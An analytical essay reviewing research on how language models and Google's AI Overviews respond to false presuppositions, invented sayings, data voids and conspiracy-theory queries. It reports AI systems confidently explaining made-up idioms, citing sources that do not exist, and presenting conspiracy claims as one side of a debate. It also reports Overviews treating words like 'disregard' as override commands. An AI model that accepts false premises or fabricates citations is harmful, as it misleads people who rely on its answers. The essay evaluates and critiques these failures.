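For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a politician had been active at another party's conference. One asked whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers asked three models every question three times. Annotators sorted the responses by whether they rejected the assumption, accepted it or were too imprecise to count as either.

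GPT-4o rejected 84 percent of the false assumptions and accepted 10 percent. Llama-3-8B rejected 16 percent and accepted 50 percent, and Mistral-7B rejected 2 percent and accepted 92 percent. The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50 percent, but its tables consistently support 16 percent. Sieker and colleagues left Mistral out of the breakdown by trigger because it accepted nearly everything.

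| Trigger type | GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o rejected | Llama accepted | Llama rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that presuppose a fact ("resent") | 14% | 82% | 50% | 19% |
| Change of state ("stopped") | 6% | 90% | 44% | 18% |
| Temporal clause ("after") | 10% | 83% | 44% | 9% |
| Temporal adjunct ("during") | 7% | 90% | 56% | 17% |
| Possessive | 6% | 74% | 44% | 22% |
| Quantifier | 4% | 86% | 49% | 13% |
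| Interaction particle | 9% | 80% | 67% | 3% |

GPT-4o most often accepted assumptions triggered by verbs like "resent", while Llama most often accepted those triggered by the small words the paper calls interaction particles. But in an analysis that accounted for the other factors, the type of trigger had little consistent effect by itself.

The plausibility of the assumption mattered more. Half the questions described a normal activity at a party conference, such as giving a speech, and the other half described something odd, such as karaoke. GPT-4o rejected 94 percent of the odd assumptions but only 74 percent of the ordinary ones. It also did worse when the politician's party was politically close to the one holding the conference. It rejected 70 percent of assumptions that put centre-left politicians at a left-wing conference or the reverse, and 91 percent when the parties were the left-wing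 Die Linke and the AfD. False assumptions are therefore most likely to go uncorrected when they sound plausible, which is also when readers most need the correction.

The companion study by Lachenmaier and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of the positions that four German parties had given to an official voting-advice tool before the 2024 European election. For each position, the researchers asked directly whether the party held it and whether it did not. They also asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the party's actual position, such as whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency.

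GPT-4o answered 76.5 percent of the direct questions correctly but rejected only 38.1 percent of the false assumptions in the loaded questions. Llama-3-8B answered 51.4 percent correctly and rejected 20.7 percent of the false assumptions, while Mistral-7B answered 61.6 percent correctly and rejected 10.4 percent.

Lack of knowledge explains part of the gap. When GPT-4o consistently got a position wrong in the direct questions, it nearly always accepted the false assumption too. But for the positions it got right in all six direct answers, it rejected the assumption in all three attempts for only 53 percent of the loaded questions. GPT-4o was also much better at direct questions whose correct answer was yes (89.5 percent) than at those whose correct answer was no (63.6 percent). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. A simpler possibility,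 which the data don't rule out, is that the model leans towards "yes".

Plausibility probably also explains the difference between GPT-4o's 84 percent in one study and its 38 percent in the other. A politician running a language course at a rival's conference is strange enough to attract attention, whereas a party's position on the euro is the kind of thing many people get wrong.

A later test with a much smaller model found the same gap between knowing a fact and correcting a falsehood about it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on falsehoods about 25 facts, changing only how the question introduced each falsehood. The model went along with 18 of the 25 when the question presupposed them, but with only 3 under another wording, which the paper labels "false premise". Both wordings covered the same facts, so the difference can't come from some facts being harder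 than others.

### Models released in 2026

Models newer than GPT-4o seem to push back more, although the improvement varies greatly between companies. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* contains 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Some refer to a plausible framework that doesn't exist, and others apply a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance.

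Arena, which ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of answers that clearly pushed back on the false assumption ranged from 2 percent to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share, and the best model from outside Anthropic was Qwen 3.5, at 78 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 48 percent, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37 percent. For several model families, more reasoning made the result worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra effort to construct an answer.

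These numbers are useful mainly for comparing models. Incoherent questions differ from coherent questions with a false assumption, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest, was also one of the three graders. Still, the scores vary too much to support a general claim that language models do or don't challenge bad questions. An answer engine's behaviour will depend a lot on which model it uses, and none of these tests covers the Gemini 4 model that Google's AI Mode now uses.

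### What carries over to keyword queries

A good answer to a keyword query doesn't have to correct anything. The question "Why do 15-minute cities cause segregation?" assumes that they do, so a good answer must address whether that's true. But someone who types "15 minute city segregation" may want figures on incomes and travel times, and a test that rewards only corrections would give no credit for supplying them.

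People disagree about what an asker assumed even when they have a full question. Yu and colleagues had people label some of the Reddit questions without seeing the popular reply, and the labelers scored only 70.9 out of 100. About a third of their mistakes came from ambiguous language or uncertainty about whether the asker had made the assumption. One such question was how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies. The asker may or may not have thought that boards run companies from day to day. The questions in CREPE average 16 words, and a four-word phrase leaves much more open to interpretation.

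The neutral questions in UPHILL are the nearest comparison to keyword searches, because they raise a claim without endorsing it. In 2023, responses to these questions agreed with 23 to 32 percent of existing false claims. About two years later, the reasoning models left 15 to 21 percent unchallenged. Agreeing with a claim and leaving it unchallenged are different measures, so the gap between the figures isn't a precise estimate of progress. But the results do show that a model can support a false claim even when the user doesn't believe it or sound as if they do.

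Those rates don't transfer directly to keywords, though. A user who types "Are vegetarians unaffected by COVID?" is asking whether a specific claim is true. "Vegetarians covid" could refer to the claim that vegetarians catch it less, catch it more or should take extra vitamins. Keywords would be safer than a neutral question if the engine gave general information without mentioning the false claim, but more dangerous if it picked one claim and explained it.

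The neutral level also mixes two kinds of template. Some ask "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and others only ask for information about it. The second kind is more like a keyword query, but the published results combine all the templates. One example that Sathyanathan and colleagues used to generate neutral questions begins "I'm interested in learning more about how", followed by the claim, which rather takes the claim for granted.

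Perhaps the most relevant result concerns the 159 UPHILL claims that fact-checkers had rated partly true and partly false. The right response to these is a balanced answer that doesn't simply agree or disagree. With neutral wording and reasoning switched on, the models in the 2026 study gave a balanced answer only 4 to 16 percent of the time. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because automatic judges are weakest at recognising such answers. But many keyword queries are about contested matters, and it is a bad sign if models take a side almost every time someone raises one neutrally.

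Grossman and colleagues ran 1,000 debate questions, on topics such as whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis. A third of the resulting Google AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 6 percent of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the Overviews went on to present both sides. The questions were about what people should do, so the opening answers weren't factual errors, but they show that an Overview can favor one side of a disputed matter when the searcher hasn't.

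The benchmarks provide the least evidence about retrieval, which matters most for keyword searches. Of the systems that Kaur and colleagues tested, only Bing Copilot searched the web, and the later studies of reasoning models and German politics tested models without a search engine. Bing Copilot's results suggest that when the user doesn't insist on a false claim, as in a keyword query, the retrieved pages largely determine whether the claim goes uncorrected. If the pattern still holds, the outcome for "15 minute city segregation" depends more on which pages match those words than on how well the model spots presuppositions.

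### A matched test

To find out whether engines treat keywords as a claim, researchers could put the same claim to the same engine in three forms:

- 15 minute city segregation
- do 15 minute cities cause segregation
- why do 15 minute cities cause segregation

The main measure would be whether the answer states the claim as fact, since this can be judged the same way for the keywords, the yes/no question and the "why" question. If answers to the keywords stated the claim about as often as answers to the yes/no question, the engine would be treating the claim as unsettled. If they stated it about as often as answers to the "why" question, the engine would be adding an assumption the searcher never expressed. Graders could separately record whether the answer corrects the claim, describes it as disputed, covers the topic without mentioning it or asks what the searcher meant. Any of these could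 be a reasonable response to keywords, but an answer to the "why" question would need to mention the claim.

The test would need true claims as well as false ones, or an engine that denied everything would get a perfect score. In the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues, the reasoning models failed to confirm 20 to 43 percent of true claims when the question was neutral.

Choosing the keywords would be the hardest part. A researcher who starts from the claim that 15-minute cities cause segregation will see that claim in the keywords they choose, but someone who starts from the opposite claim could choose the same four words. Researchers would do better to take phrases from real search logs and ask people who know nothing about the study to write down what each one suggests. They could then keep the phrases for which a false claim is one common reading among several.

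Each search would also need several runs. Grossman and colleagues compared the ranked lists of sources behind AI Overviews on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two runs of the same search scored 0.69 on average. Trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", lowered the score to 0.49. Researchers who ran each form only once could easily mistake this instability for an effect of the wording. Since Overviews appear less often for keywords than for questions, they would also have to report how often each form got an answer, and compare the answers only for claims where all three forms got one.

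Only false claims that the engine asserts under one wording but not the other show which wording is worse. Suppose there were 20 such claims, 15 asserted only for the keywords and 5 only for the yes/no question. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. If the engine handled most claims the same way under both wordings, it might take several hundred claims to find 20 that it handled differently.

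A further test could show how much of the difference between answers comes from retrieval and how much from the way the model writes them. The researchers would save the pages retrieved for each of the three wordings, then give a model one fixed set of pages with each wording in turn. Any remaining difference would come from how the model writes the answer. They could then keep the wording fixed and swap the pages to measure the effect of retrieval.

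Nobody appears to have published a test that gives answer engines keyword versions of questions containing a false assumption. Lachenmaier and colleagues compared direct questions with loaded ones about the same facts, but used no keywords and no search engine. Grossman and colleagues came close by running keyword versions of Google questions, but those were ordinary factual questions, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true. Their method would work just as well on questions about false claims, though somebody would have to read the answers.

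## Made-up sayings explained as if they were real

In April 2025, people began testing AI Overviews for fun. They typed made-up sayings into Google, followed by the word "meaning", and often got confident explanations. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thinks a user of the social network Threads noticed this first.

The results spread as jokes, but they are useful evidence because the searches were keyword queries, which the benchmarks mostly leave out. The searchers could also be fairly sure that the saying wasn't established, because they had just made it up.

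### "You can't lick a badger twice"

The best-known example came from Greg Jenner, who made up "You can't lick a badger twice" and posted Google's explanation on Bluesky. Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* quotes the answer, which called the saying an "idiom" meaning that you can't deceive someone again after tricking them once.

That's a reasonable reading of the words. "Lick" is an old informal word for "beat", and the sentence sounds like a proverb about an animal that learns from its first defeat. Someone who came across it in a novel might well interpret it the same way. The AI Overview's answer would have had little wrong with it if it had been presented as a guess about an unfamiliar sentence.

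The mistake is in the opening words, "The idiom". Because "the" is a presupposition trigger, the answer presupposes that the idiom exists and asserts only what it means. Here the searcher has to decide whether to accommodate the assumption, and most probably will, because people who look up a saying often don't know whether it is established and expect Google to know.

The searcher who typed "meaning" assumed only that the sentence means something, not that it's an established idiom, since people also look up the meaning of song lyrics and lines from text messages. Google's guess that it was an idiom was probably sensible, because many phrases that people look up this way are real expressions, but the answer presented that guess as a fact.

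Some answers also supplied an origin. A reader called Gadi described another test in a comment on *Hallucinated proverbs* by the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2025). Gadi searched for "You can't get a song out of Mitzi meaning" and got no AI Overview. Google's drop-down menu then suggested adding "origin", which presupposes that the saying has one. With that addition, an AI Overview explained the expression as describing a stubborn person and traced it to the name Mitzi, a nickname for Maria, which it translated as "sea of bitterness".

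When Gadi repeated the search, the new answer said that the saying described a quiet person and had no specific origin. This corrected the invented origin, but the answer also called the saying "a common idiom", which strengthened the false claim that it was real.

### Whether asking for a meaning excuses the answer

One defence of these answers is that someone who asks what a saying means is asking for an interpretation. A teacher asked about an unfamiliar proverb would probably try to work out its meaning, and some of the AI Overviews hedged, as a careful teacher would. The strength of this defence depends on which claims they hedged.

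The table below compares the badger answer with examples from Willison, Zwicky's reader and Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*.

| Invented saying | How the answer described it | Hedge in the published wording |
|---|---|---|
| You can't lick a badger twice | "The idiom" | None |
| A swan won't prevent a hurricane | "The saying" | None |
| You can't golf without a fish | A riddle or play on words | A golf ball "might be seen as" a fish |
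| Eat the biggest chalupa first | A playful way of giving advice | None |
| You can't get a song out of Mitzi (first answer) | "An expression" | The name is "likely" the source |
| You can't get a song out of Mitzi (second answer) | "A common idiom" | None |

The hedges are about whether a golf ball looks like a fish and where the Mitzi saying came from. None of them is about whether people use the saying, so the defence covers the interpretations but not the claim that an established expression existed.

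These examples can't show how often Google made the mistake, because people share the funniest results. Zwicky's first attempt, "Mama doesn't do the frug", produced only information about a dance called the frug and a suggestion that the searcher might have meant "do the drug".

The links attached to the answers didn't support them either. In the answer Willison got about the swan, the bird symbolised something small and harmless, and the hurricane something overwhelming. The links beside it went to an article about Hurricane Milton as a "black swan event" and a 2014 article on coping with black swans. *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, from the news outlet SAN, reports a similar mismatch for "milk the thunder meaning". The AI Overview cited a page on odd English phrases that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned milking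 thunder. In both cases, the pages shared only some words with the saying. Comparing the answers with the pages they cite, as Xu and colleagues did in their study, would have caught this.

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, defends absurd answers on other grounds. Sarkar argues that someone who asks an AI system how many rocks to eat already knows the answer and wants something ridiculous to show other people, so a ridiculous answer is correct for that purpose. Sarkar developed the argument in 2024, before the badger saying became known, but it fits Jenner's search well.

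It fits much less well when someone really wants to know. Sarkar accepts that an answer can mislead people when its absurdity isn't obvious, and leaves such cases for later work. Invented sayings are often such cases. Engadget's "Rope won't pull a dead fish" sounds no stranger than many real proverbs, and an English learner who had misheard a saying would have no easy way to tell that it wasn't real.

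Telling searchers that a saying doesn't exist could also mislead them. Zwicky describes a 2024 comic strip in which a teenager invents the idiom "had the radish" to see whether it will catch on. Wolfgang Mieder, a scholar of proverbs, then recognised it as an expression some people in Vermont use for things that are worn out or done for. Failing to find a saying is good evidence that it isn't common, but weak evidence that nobody uses it. An answer engine could say that it had found no page using the expression and then offer its best guess at the meaning, which would keep the useful part of the badger answer.

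### Data voids

Google responded to the press within days. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) quoted its statement, which described the searches as "nonsensical or 'false premise'". Google said that its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available for such searches, and that an AI Overview sometimes appears as well to provide "helpful context". It also blamed data voids and told Android Authority that it had made changes to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them.

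The term "data void" comes from work at Microsoft. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, use it for search terms where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Many searches fall somewhere between "basketball", which has almost endless relevant pages, and a random string of letters, which probably has none. One example is "Harrold-Oklaunion", the name of a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for it, but most of the first page came from sites that automatically generate a page for every town. Golebiewski and boyd warned that anyone who wrote a few pages about the place could probably get them onto the first page of results.

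A keyword query can lead to one side of an argument even when the query doesn't state that side. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. According to Golebiewski and boyd, only white supremacist communities were making websites that used that phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase, which gave search engines a wider range of pages to show.

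Press coverage also gave search engines something to find for some of the joke sayings. Zwicky searched for "a loose dog won't surf", which had appeared in a WIRED article about the problem. The AI Overview cited the article but called the phrase "a playful idiom invented by Google AI Overviews". It gave the phrase a meaning and, in the next sentence, called it nonsensical. Once journalists have written about an invented saying, searching for it again mostly tests how well the engine uses their coverage.

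When Jenner searched for the badger saying, though, there was presumably no page about it, and the language model wrote the explanation itself. An earlier AI Overview that recommended eating at least one small rock a day did rely on a page. Sarkar traces that advice to a satirical article in the Onion, and Google (2024) explained that the answer had "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

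For the same reason, Google's comparison with featured snippets is not very reassuring. Its statement put the accuracy of AI Overviews on a par with that of snippets. But Google copies a snippet from a web page, so it can't produce a definition of a saying that nobody has defined. It can only show a passage about something else, which the searcher has a fair chance of noticing. (Google had also been trying since 2022 to keep snippets from answering questions with false premises.)

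### The warning in an empty results page

Someone who looks up a half-remembered proverb and gets no matches will suspect that they have the words wrong. Android Authority noticed that the results page for one invented saying included a message that Google had found no results for the exact phrase. But the page also displayed a fluent explanation of the phrase, and a reader who believed the explanation had little reason to look for evidence against it.

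Google also has banners for such cases, including one for searches where it can't find particularly good matches. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for these banners by running 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. They ran the whole set in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Each time, about 1 percent of the queries returned a banner, and at least 97.9 percent of those banners warned of poor matches.

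Banners warning that the results might be unreliable were much rarer. Only 301 queries returned one in the first round, often because they concerned conspiracy theories, and none did in the last. The banners stopped appearing in August 2024, although the average quality of the websites in the results had hardly changed. They were erratic even while Google was using them. When the researchers repeated the 301 searches every few hours, about 3 percent of the queries with a banner lost it from one repeat to the next. Searchers therefore couldn't assume that results without a warning were reliable.

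Answer engines other than Google have also explained a made-up theory as if it were real. In *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) describe searching for "Jevin's theory of social echoes" (Jevin is West's first name) on Perplexity in January 2024 and on Arc Search in February. Both confidently described the theory and gave false citations for it. Memon and West point out that a traditional search engine would typically have returned no match, whereas language models tend to guess.

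This query contains a stronger assumption than the badger search does. Although the query is only a noun phrase, the possessive "Jevin's" presupposes that someone called Jevin has such a theory. The answers are also harder to defend. A reader can work out a plausible meaning for a saying from its words, but nobody can work out what a particular person has argued from the words "social echoes" without a source that describes the theory.

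An engine can also fill a gap by misreporting a real source to fit the query. In November 2023, Memon and West typed "problems with abort" into an early version of AI Overviews and got the answer that having an abortion quadrupled the risk of infection. The newspaper article it cited had reported nearly the opposite. Among women whose waters had broken too early, those who continued the pregnancy were four times as likely to get an infection as those who ended it. The correctly spelled query, "problems with abortion", had produced a credible answer. With the typo, the engine seems to have taken the statistic from the article and the idea that abortion causes problems from the search words.

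### "Disregard" as an instruction

In May 2026, AI Overviews misinterpreted some even shorter searches. People who typed "disregard" into Google, presumably to look up the word, got the reply "Understood. Message disregarded." instead of a definition, according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). They had to scroll past a large blank space below the reply to reach the link to Merriam-Webster's dictionary.

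Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) gives another version, in which someone searched for a single word and got the reply "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." The reply treated the word as a command and implied an earlier conversation, but there was no previous prompt.

The site found the same problem with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget". Adding "definition" to the search didn't seem to help, although a keyword query can hardly make its purpose clearer. The fault was also intermittent. Engadget staff tried a search twice in a private browser window and got the usual dictionary box once and an AI Overview once, according to *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026).

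Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who tells a colleague to disregard an email uses the word "disregard", while someone who looks it up in a dictionary only mentions it. A search query gives few clues about which the searcher is doing, since people rarely put quotation marks around a word they want to look up. With the badger, Google correctly treated the query as a mention of a phrase but wrongly explained it as an established one. With "disregard", it responded as if the searcher were using the word rather than mentioning it.

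The "disregard" mistake was more obvious than the explanation of the badger saying, but probably less harmful. Someone who wants a definition will see that "Message disregarded" isn't one, and will scroll down or search again. The badger explanation looks like a correct explanation of a real idiom, so it gives readers no reason to check it.

Google told reporters that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that it would release a fix soon. It also told MacRumors that the fault was unrelated to the new version of Search it had announced that week. In June, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the fault more fully on a podcast summarised in PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers*. Google had been adding definitions for many more words in many more languages, and some of the new words clashed with terms that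 the system treated as instructions. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said, adding that Google had since fixed it.

*Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a related mistake that came to light in the same month, in which the engine took a search as a remark addressed to it. A Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and got the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta tried similar phrases and got a mixture of affectionate replies and ordinary explanations. Oddly, the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude gave more reserved replies when Mehta said the same thing to them, although there it really would be a remark to the machine.

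### Later answers to searches with no matches

*Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, October 2026) reports that AI Overviews often appear when no web pages match a query or when Google suspects a typo. For one apparently random query, the AI Overview suggested that the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and invited the searcher to explain what they needed. The page also showed the picture of a man fishing that Google uses when it has no results. Schwartz doubts that this behaviour is new.

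That reply is much better than an invented definition because it tells the searcher that something is probably wrong with the query. But a random string of letters is easy to recognize because it doesn't look like language. An invented saying uses ordinary words in a familiar pattern, so an engine that handles the random string well could still explain the badger saying as if it were real.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic retest of AI Overviews with newly invented sayings. The closest later evidence is *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), which tests language models on 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. Some changed one word of a real proverb, so that the sun, rather than the moon, "won't stay behind the clouds". Others reversed a proverb's meaning, imitated only its form, or added convincing cultural references. Native speakers confirmed that none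 of them appeared in dictionaries or ordinary use.

The researchers asked six models whether each expression was real and, separately, whether it was fake. The table shows how often each model accepted a fake expression as real under the wording with the better result and the one with the worse.

| Model | Fakes accepted, better wording | Fakes accepted, worse wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
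| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 94.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 recognised nearly all the fakes when the researchers worded the question one way and accepted most of them when they worded it the other way. The models generally had more trouble with reversed proverbs and with fakes that copied only a proverb's form. The badger saying is of this last type, since it follows the pattern of a folk warning without altering a particular one.

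All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. This part of the test also contained no genuine idioms, so a model that labelled every expression fake would have got a perfect score. The test was easier than the Google searches in one respect, because Hosseini and colleagues asked outright whether each expression was genuine. Someone who types a saying and "meaning" hasn't asked that, so the engine has to check this without being prompted.

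## Search terms drawn from conspiracy theories

Believers in conspiracy theories have often written a great deal about them, so a searcher who uses believers' vocabulary may get believers' pages. A made-up saying, by contrast, usually has no page about it for an engine to draw on. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026), from research on this problem at Queensland University of Technology, gives "15 minute city segregation" as an example of a query that could suggest the searcher believes a conspiracy theory, unlike plain "15-minute cities".

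According to that theory, 15-minute cities are a plan by a global elite to monitor and control residents. The study, published in the journal *Media International Australia*, also covered the much older chemtrail theory, that the trails behind aircraft come from a secret programme to modify the weather or climate.

### An audit of two theories

*Conspiracy Theories on Google* (Parker, 2026) used 65 search queries about chemtrails and 53 about 15-minute cities. The study took the wordings from online forums and Google Trends and sorted them into general queries and ones that reflected conspiratorial beliefs. A program ran the queries from Sydney twice a day from 14 to 20 January 2026 and saved the first page of results, along with any AI Overview. This produced 1,629 observations and 1,342 AI-generated texts.

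If each text came from a different results page, Google wrote an Overview for about 82 percent of the searches. Xu and colleagues found a rate of only 9.5 percent for trending searches that weren't phrased as questions. The two sets of queries differ in many ways, and some of the Australian ones may have been questions, but Google clearly doesn't withhold Overviews on these two subjects just because people argue about them.

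According to Parker, conspiratorial queries returned proportionally more links to news and social media, including some posts that favoured the theories, while general queries returned more links to government sites. Government sites weren't always safe sources, though. On 46 occasions, the chemtrails results included a 2012 question on the European Parliament's website that listed themes of the theory. The reply refuting it was behind a link that readers could easily miss.

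The researchers picked 80 Overviews at random and recorded whether each one ignored, mentioned, debunked or promoted the conspiracy theory. On both topics, Overviews for conspiratorial queries generally debunked the theory. None of the chemtrails Overviews promoted it, and they debunked it more often when the query was more conspiratorial. But the debunking was brief, and often did little more than call the theory "misinformation". Someone wondering about the trails would learn that Google's answer rejected the theory, but not why aircraft leave trails.

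The results for 15-minute cities were worse. Five of the 40 Overviews on that topic, or 12.5 percent, presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Some Overviews promoted conspiratorial beliefs while debunking the theory.

The 12.5 percent comes from only five of 40 Overviews, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 26 percent. The 40 Overviews came from at most 53 queries, which the program ran up to 14 times each, so some of the five may be near-copies of each other. The difference between the topics is also uncertain, because all five would fall on the same topic about 5 percent of the time even if the topic made no difference. The 12.5 percent covers the whole topic, so the rate for conspiratorial queries alone could be higher.

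### What "segregation" adds

Adding "segregation" to "15 minute city" implies a claim without a presupposition trigger, and the claim depends on which meaning of "segregation" the reader has in mind. Planners use the word for rich and poor people, or different ethnic groups, living apart, and it is reasonable to study whether a planning policy increases this. In the conspiracy theory, the word presumably means that the authorities will divide a city into zones and keep residents in their own. An engine that recognised only the conspiracy theory's meaning would warn a planning student about misinformation, while recognising only the planners' meaning might lead it to give a believer a list of studies that seem to confirm the theory.

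Kasianenko and colleagues call queries like "15 minute city segregation" conspiratorial because of the beliefs their words reflect. The label makes sense in an audit of what people find when they search with those words, although people who doubt the theories may use them too. The researchers use this query to illustrate how wording changed the Overviews, but their article doesn't quote Google's answer to it. The example is therefore good evidence that one noun can change an Overview, but it doesn't show that Google stated the segregation as fact.

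The word "chemtrails" implies that the trails are chemicals. Believers and debunkers both use it, and a searcher who wanted to avoid it would need to know the term "contrails". "15-minute city", by contrast, is a planners' term that implies nothing sinister, so a search for it suggests suspicion only if it includes another word such as "segregation" or "control".

### False claims as one side of a debate

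The published example of an Overview that gave the theory some legitimacy answered the search "15 minute cities versus smart cities control". It reasonably explained that a 15-minute city may use digital technology to manage its resources but doesn't have to. It then added that "the control aspect is where critics focus their backlash", and that this blurred the line between convenience and surveillance. Parker describes other Overviews that used labels such as "fears" and "misunderstandings" while repeating claims about hidden agendas to control or divide communities. One pointed to a video about whether the 15-minute city was a "utopia" or a "control trap".

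The smart-cities answer is partly defensible. Smart cities do collect data about residents, and many people who don't believe in a plot by a global elite worry about who will see it. The searcher had also typed "control", so an answer that ignored the word would have been unhelpful. But "critics" covers both people with ordinary privacy concerns and people who think the whole planning idea is a plot, and the Overview included their objections to control without identifying which have any evidence behind them.

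None of this states the theory as fact, so the 12.5 percent isn't comparable with the rates at which models in the benchmarks accepted false claims. Google gave a balanced answer where one side was baseless, which is nearly the opposite of the problem in one benchmark, where reasoning models seldom gave balanced answers about partly true claims. An engine has to identify which claim the searcher means before it can determine how balanced the answer should be. "15 minute city segregation" could call for a balanced answer about income segregation or a flat denial that anyone plans to lock people into zones.

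### An earlier result for chemtrails

In November 2025, two months before the audit, Kasianenko presented related work on chemtrails at an Australian conference. Axel Bruns, a co-author, summarised the talk in a blog post, *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025). He wrote that the Overviews "usually did not push back explicitly against conspiracist beliefs", which seems to conflict with the audit's finding that Overviews for conspiratorial searches generally debunked the theories.

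The conflict may be smaller than it looks. In January, the Overviews on chemtrails seldom mentioned the conspiracy theory, so most of them couldn't have pushed back against it. The standards may also have differed, since a researcher could reasonably count a sentence containing the word "misinformation" as debunking but not as explicit pushback.

The talk also used different queries. Its abstract, *Searching for the Truth* (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2026), describes long, conversational queries based on forum posts about geoengineering and weather modification. Geoengineering is a real field of research that conspiracy theorists often cite as proof of a plot, so a search in their words can look like a search about science. "Fake clouds", for instance, sometimes produced a general Overview about geoengineering. Someone who typed it out of suspicion would get an accurate answer that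 didn't mention the suspicion, and might take it as confirmation. A query containing "chemtrails", by contrast, names a widely debunked theory.

This difference in queries is probably the best explanation. However, Google could have changed its system between the two studies, and answers also vary from one run to the next. Rerunning the November queries and applying the January coding rules would help separate these possibilities.

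The studies also differed on the ordinary links. In the November study, results clustered by theme, and whether a query supported or opposed the theory made little difference. In the January study, conspiratorial wording changed the results. Both findings could be true if search engines respond more to a query's subject than to its attitude. A believer and a sceptic who both mention cloud seeding would then get similar pages, but adding "control" or "segregation" to "15 minute city" would change the results because it changes the subject as well as the tone.

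Choosing realistic queries is still a problem for this kind of research. Bruns (2026) reports that Kasianenko gave another talk in September on using a hackathon to work out how people might phrase their searches.

### Whether matching words explains the results

Google responded that AI Overviews work like traditional search because they "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". It added that the vast majority of them provide accurate information, and that when its features misread a page or miss context, it uses those cases to improve them.

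Word matching explains a good deal, since adding "control" to a search about 15-minute cities will bring up more pages by people who fear them. It may also explain why wording mattered most for lesser-known narratives. Journalists and scientists have been debunking chemtrails for decades, and their pages use the believers' terms to reject them. A newer claim may not have attracted many such pages yet, which would make its vocabulary close to a data void.

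Kasianenko and colleagues argue that the chemtrails results show that Google has effective guardrails, which it should extend to newer theories. After researchers criticised Google in 2015 for making chemtrails beliefs prominent, it demoted the problematic results. For *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) ran searches such as "flat earth" and "qanon" on five search engines, and Google was the only one that didn't consistently show pages promoting conspiracy theories. But good answers about chemtrails could come from Google's guardrails, from the abundance of debunking pages or from both. If they come mainly from the debunking pages, Google can't simply extend the protection to a theory that nobody has debunked yet.

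Other findings are harder to explain by word matching. Kasianenko and colleagues found that Overviews tended to feature more commercial sources than the ordinary lists of results did. One Overview cited an Amazon listing for a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in Overviews were missing from the first page of results displayed with them. Each Overview and its list of results came from the same search terms, so something else must also affect which sources an Overview uses. One possible cause is the additional searches that Google says its models may run.

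Keyword matching alone might produce a list of links with a planner's page above a conspiracy theorist's video, but it wouldn't produce a sentence presenting the two as sides of a debate. When an Overview calls conspiracy theorists "critics", the language model has either generated that description itself or copied it from a page without attribution. Comparing the five problematic Overviews with the pages they cited would show which happened.

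Google's comment about accuracy doesn't address this problem. "Critics focus on control" is true if some critics do, but it can still mislead a reader about how strong their case is. The comparison with traditional search may not help Google legally either. Kasianenko and colleagues mention a recent Munich court ruling that Google was liable for false claims in its Overviews, even though Google argued that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

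### Chatbots and full questions

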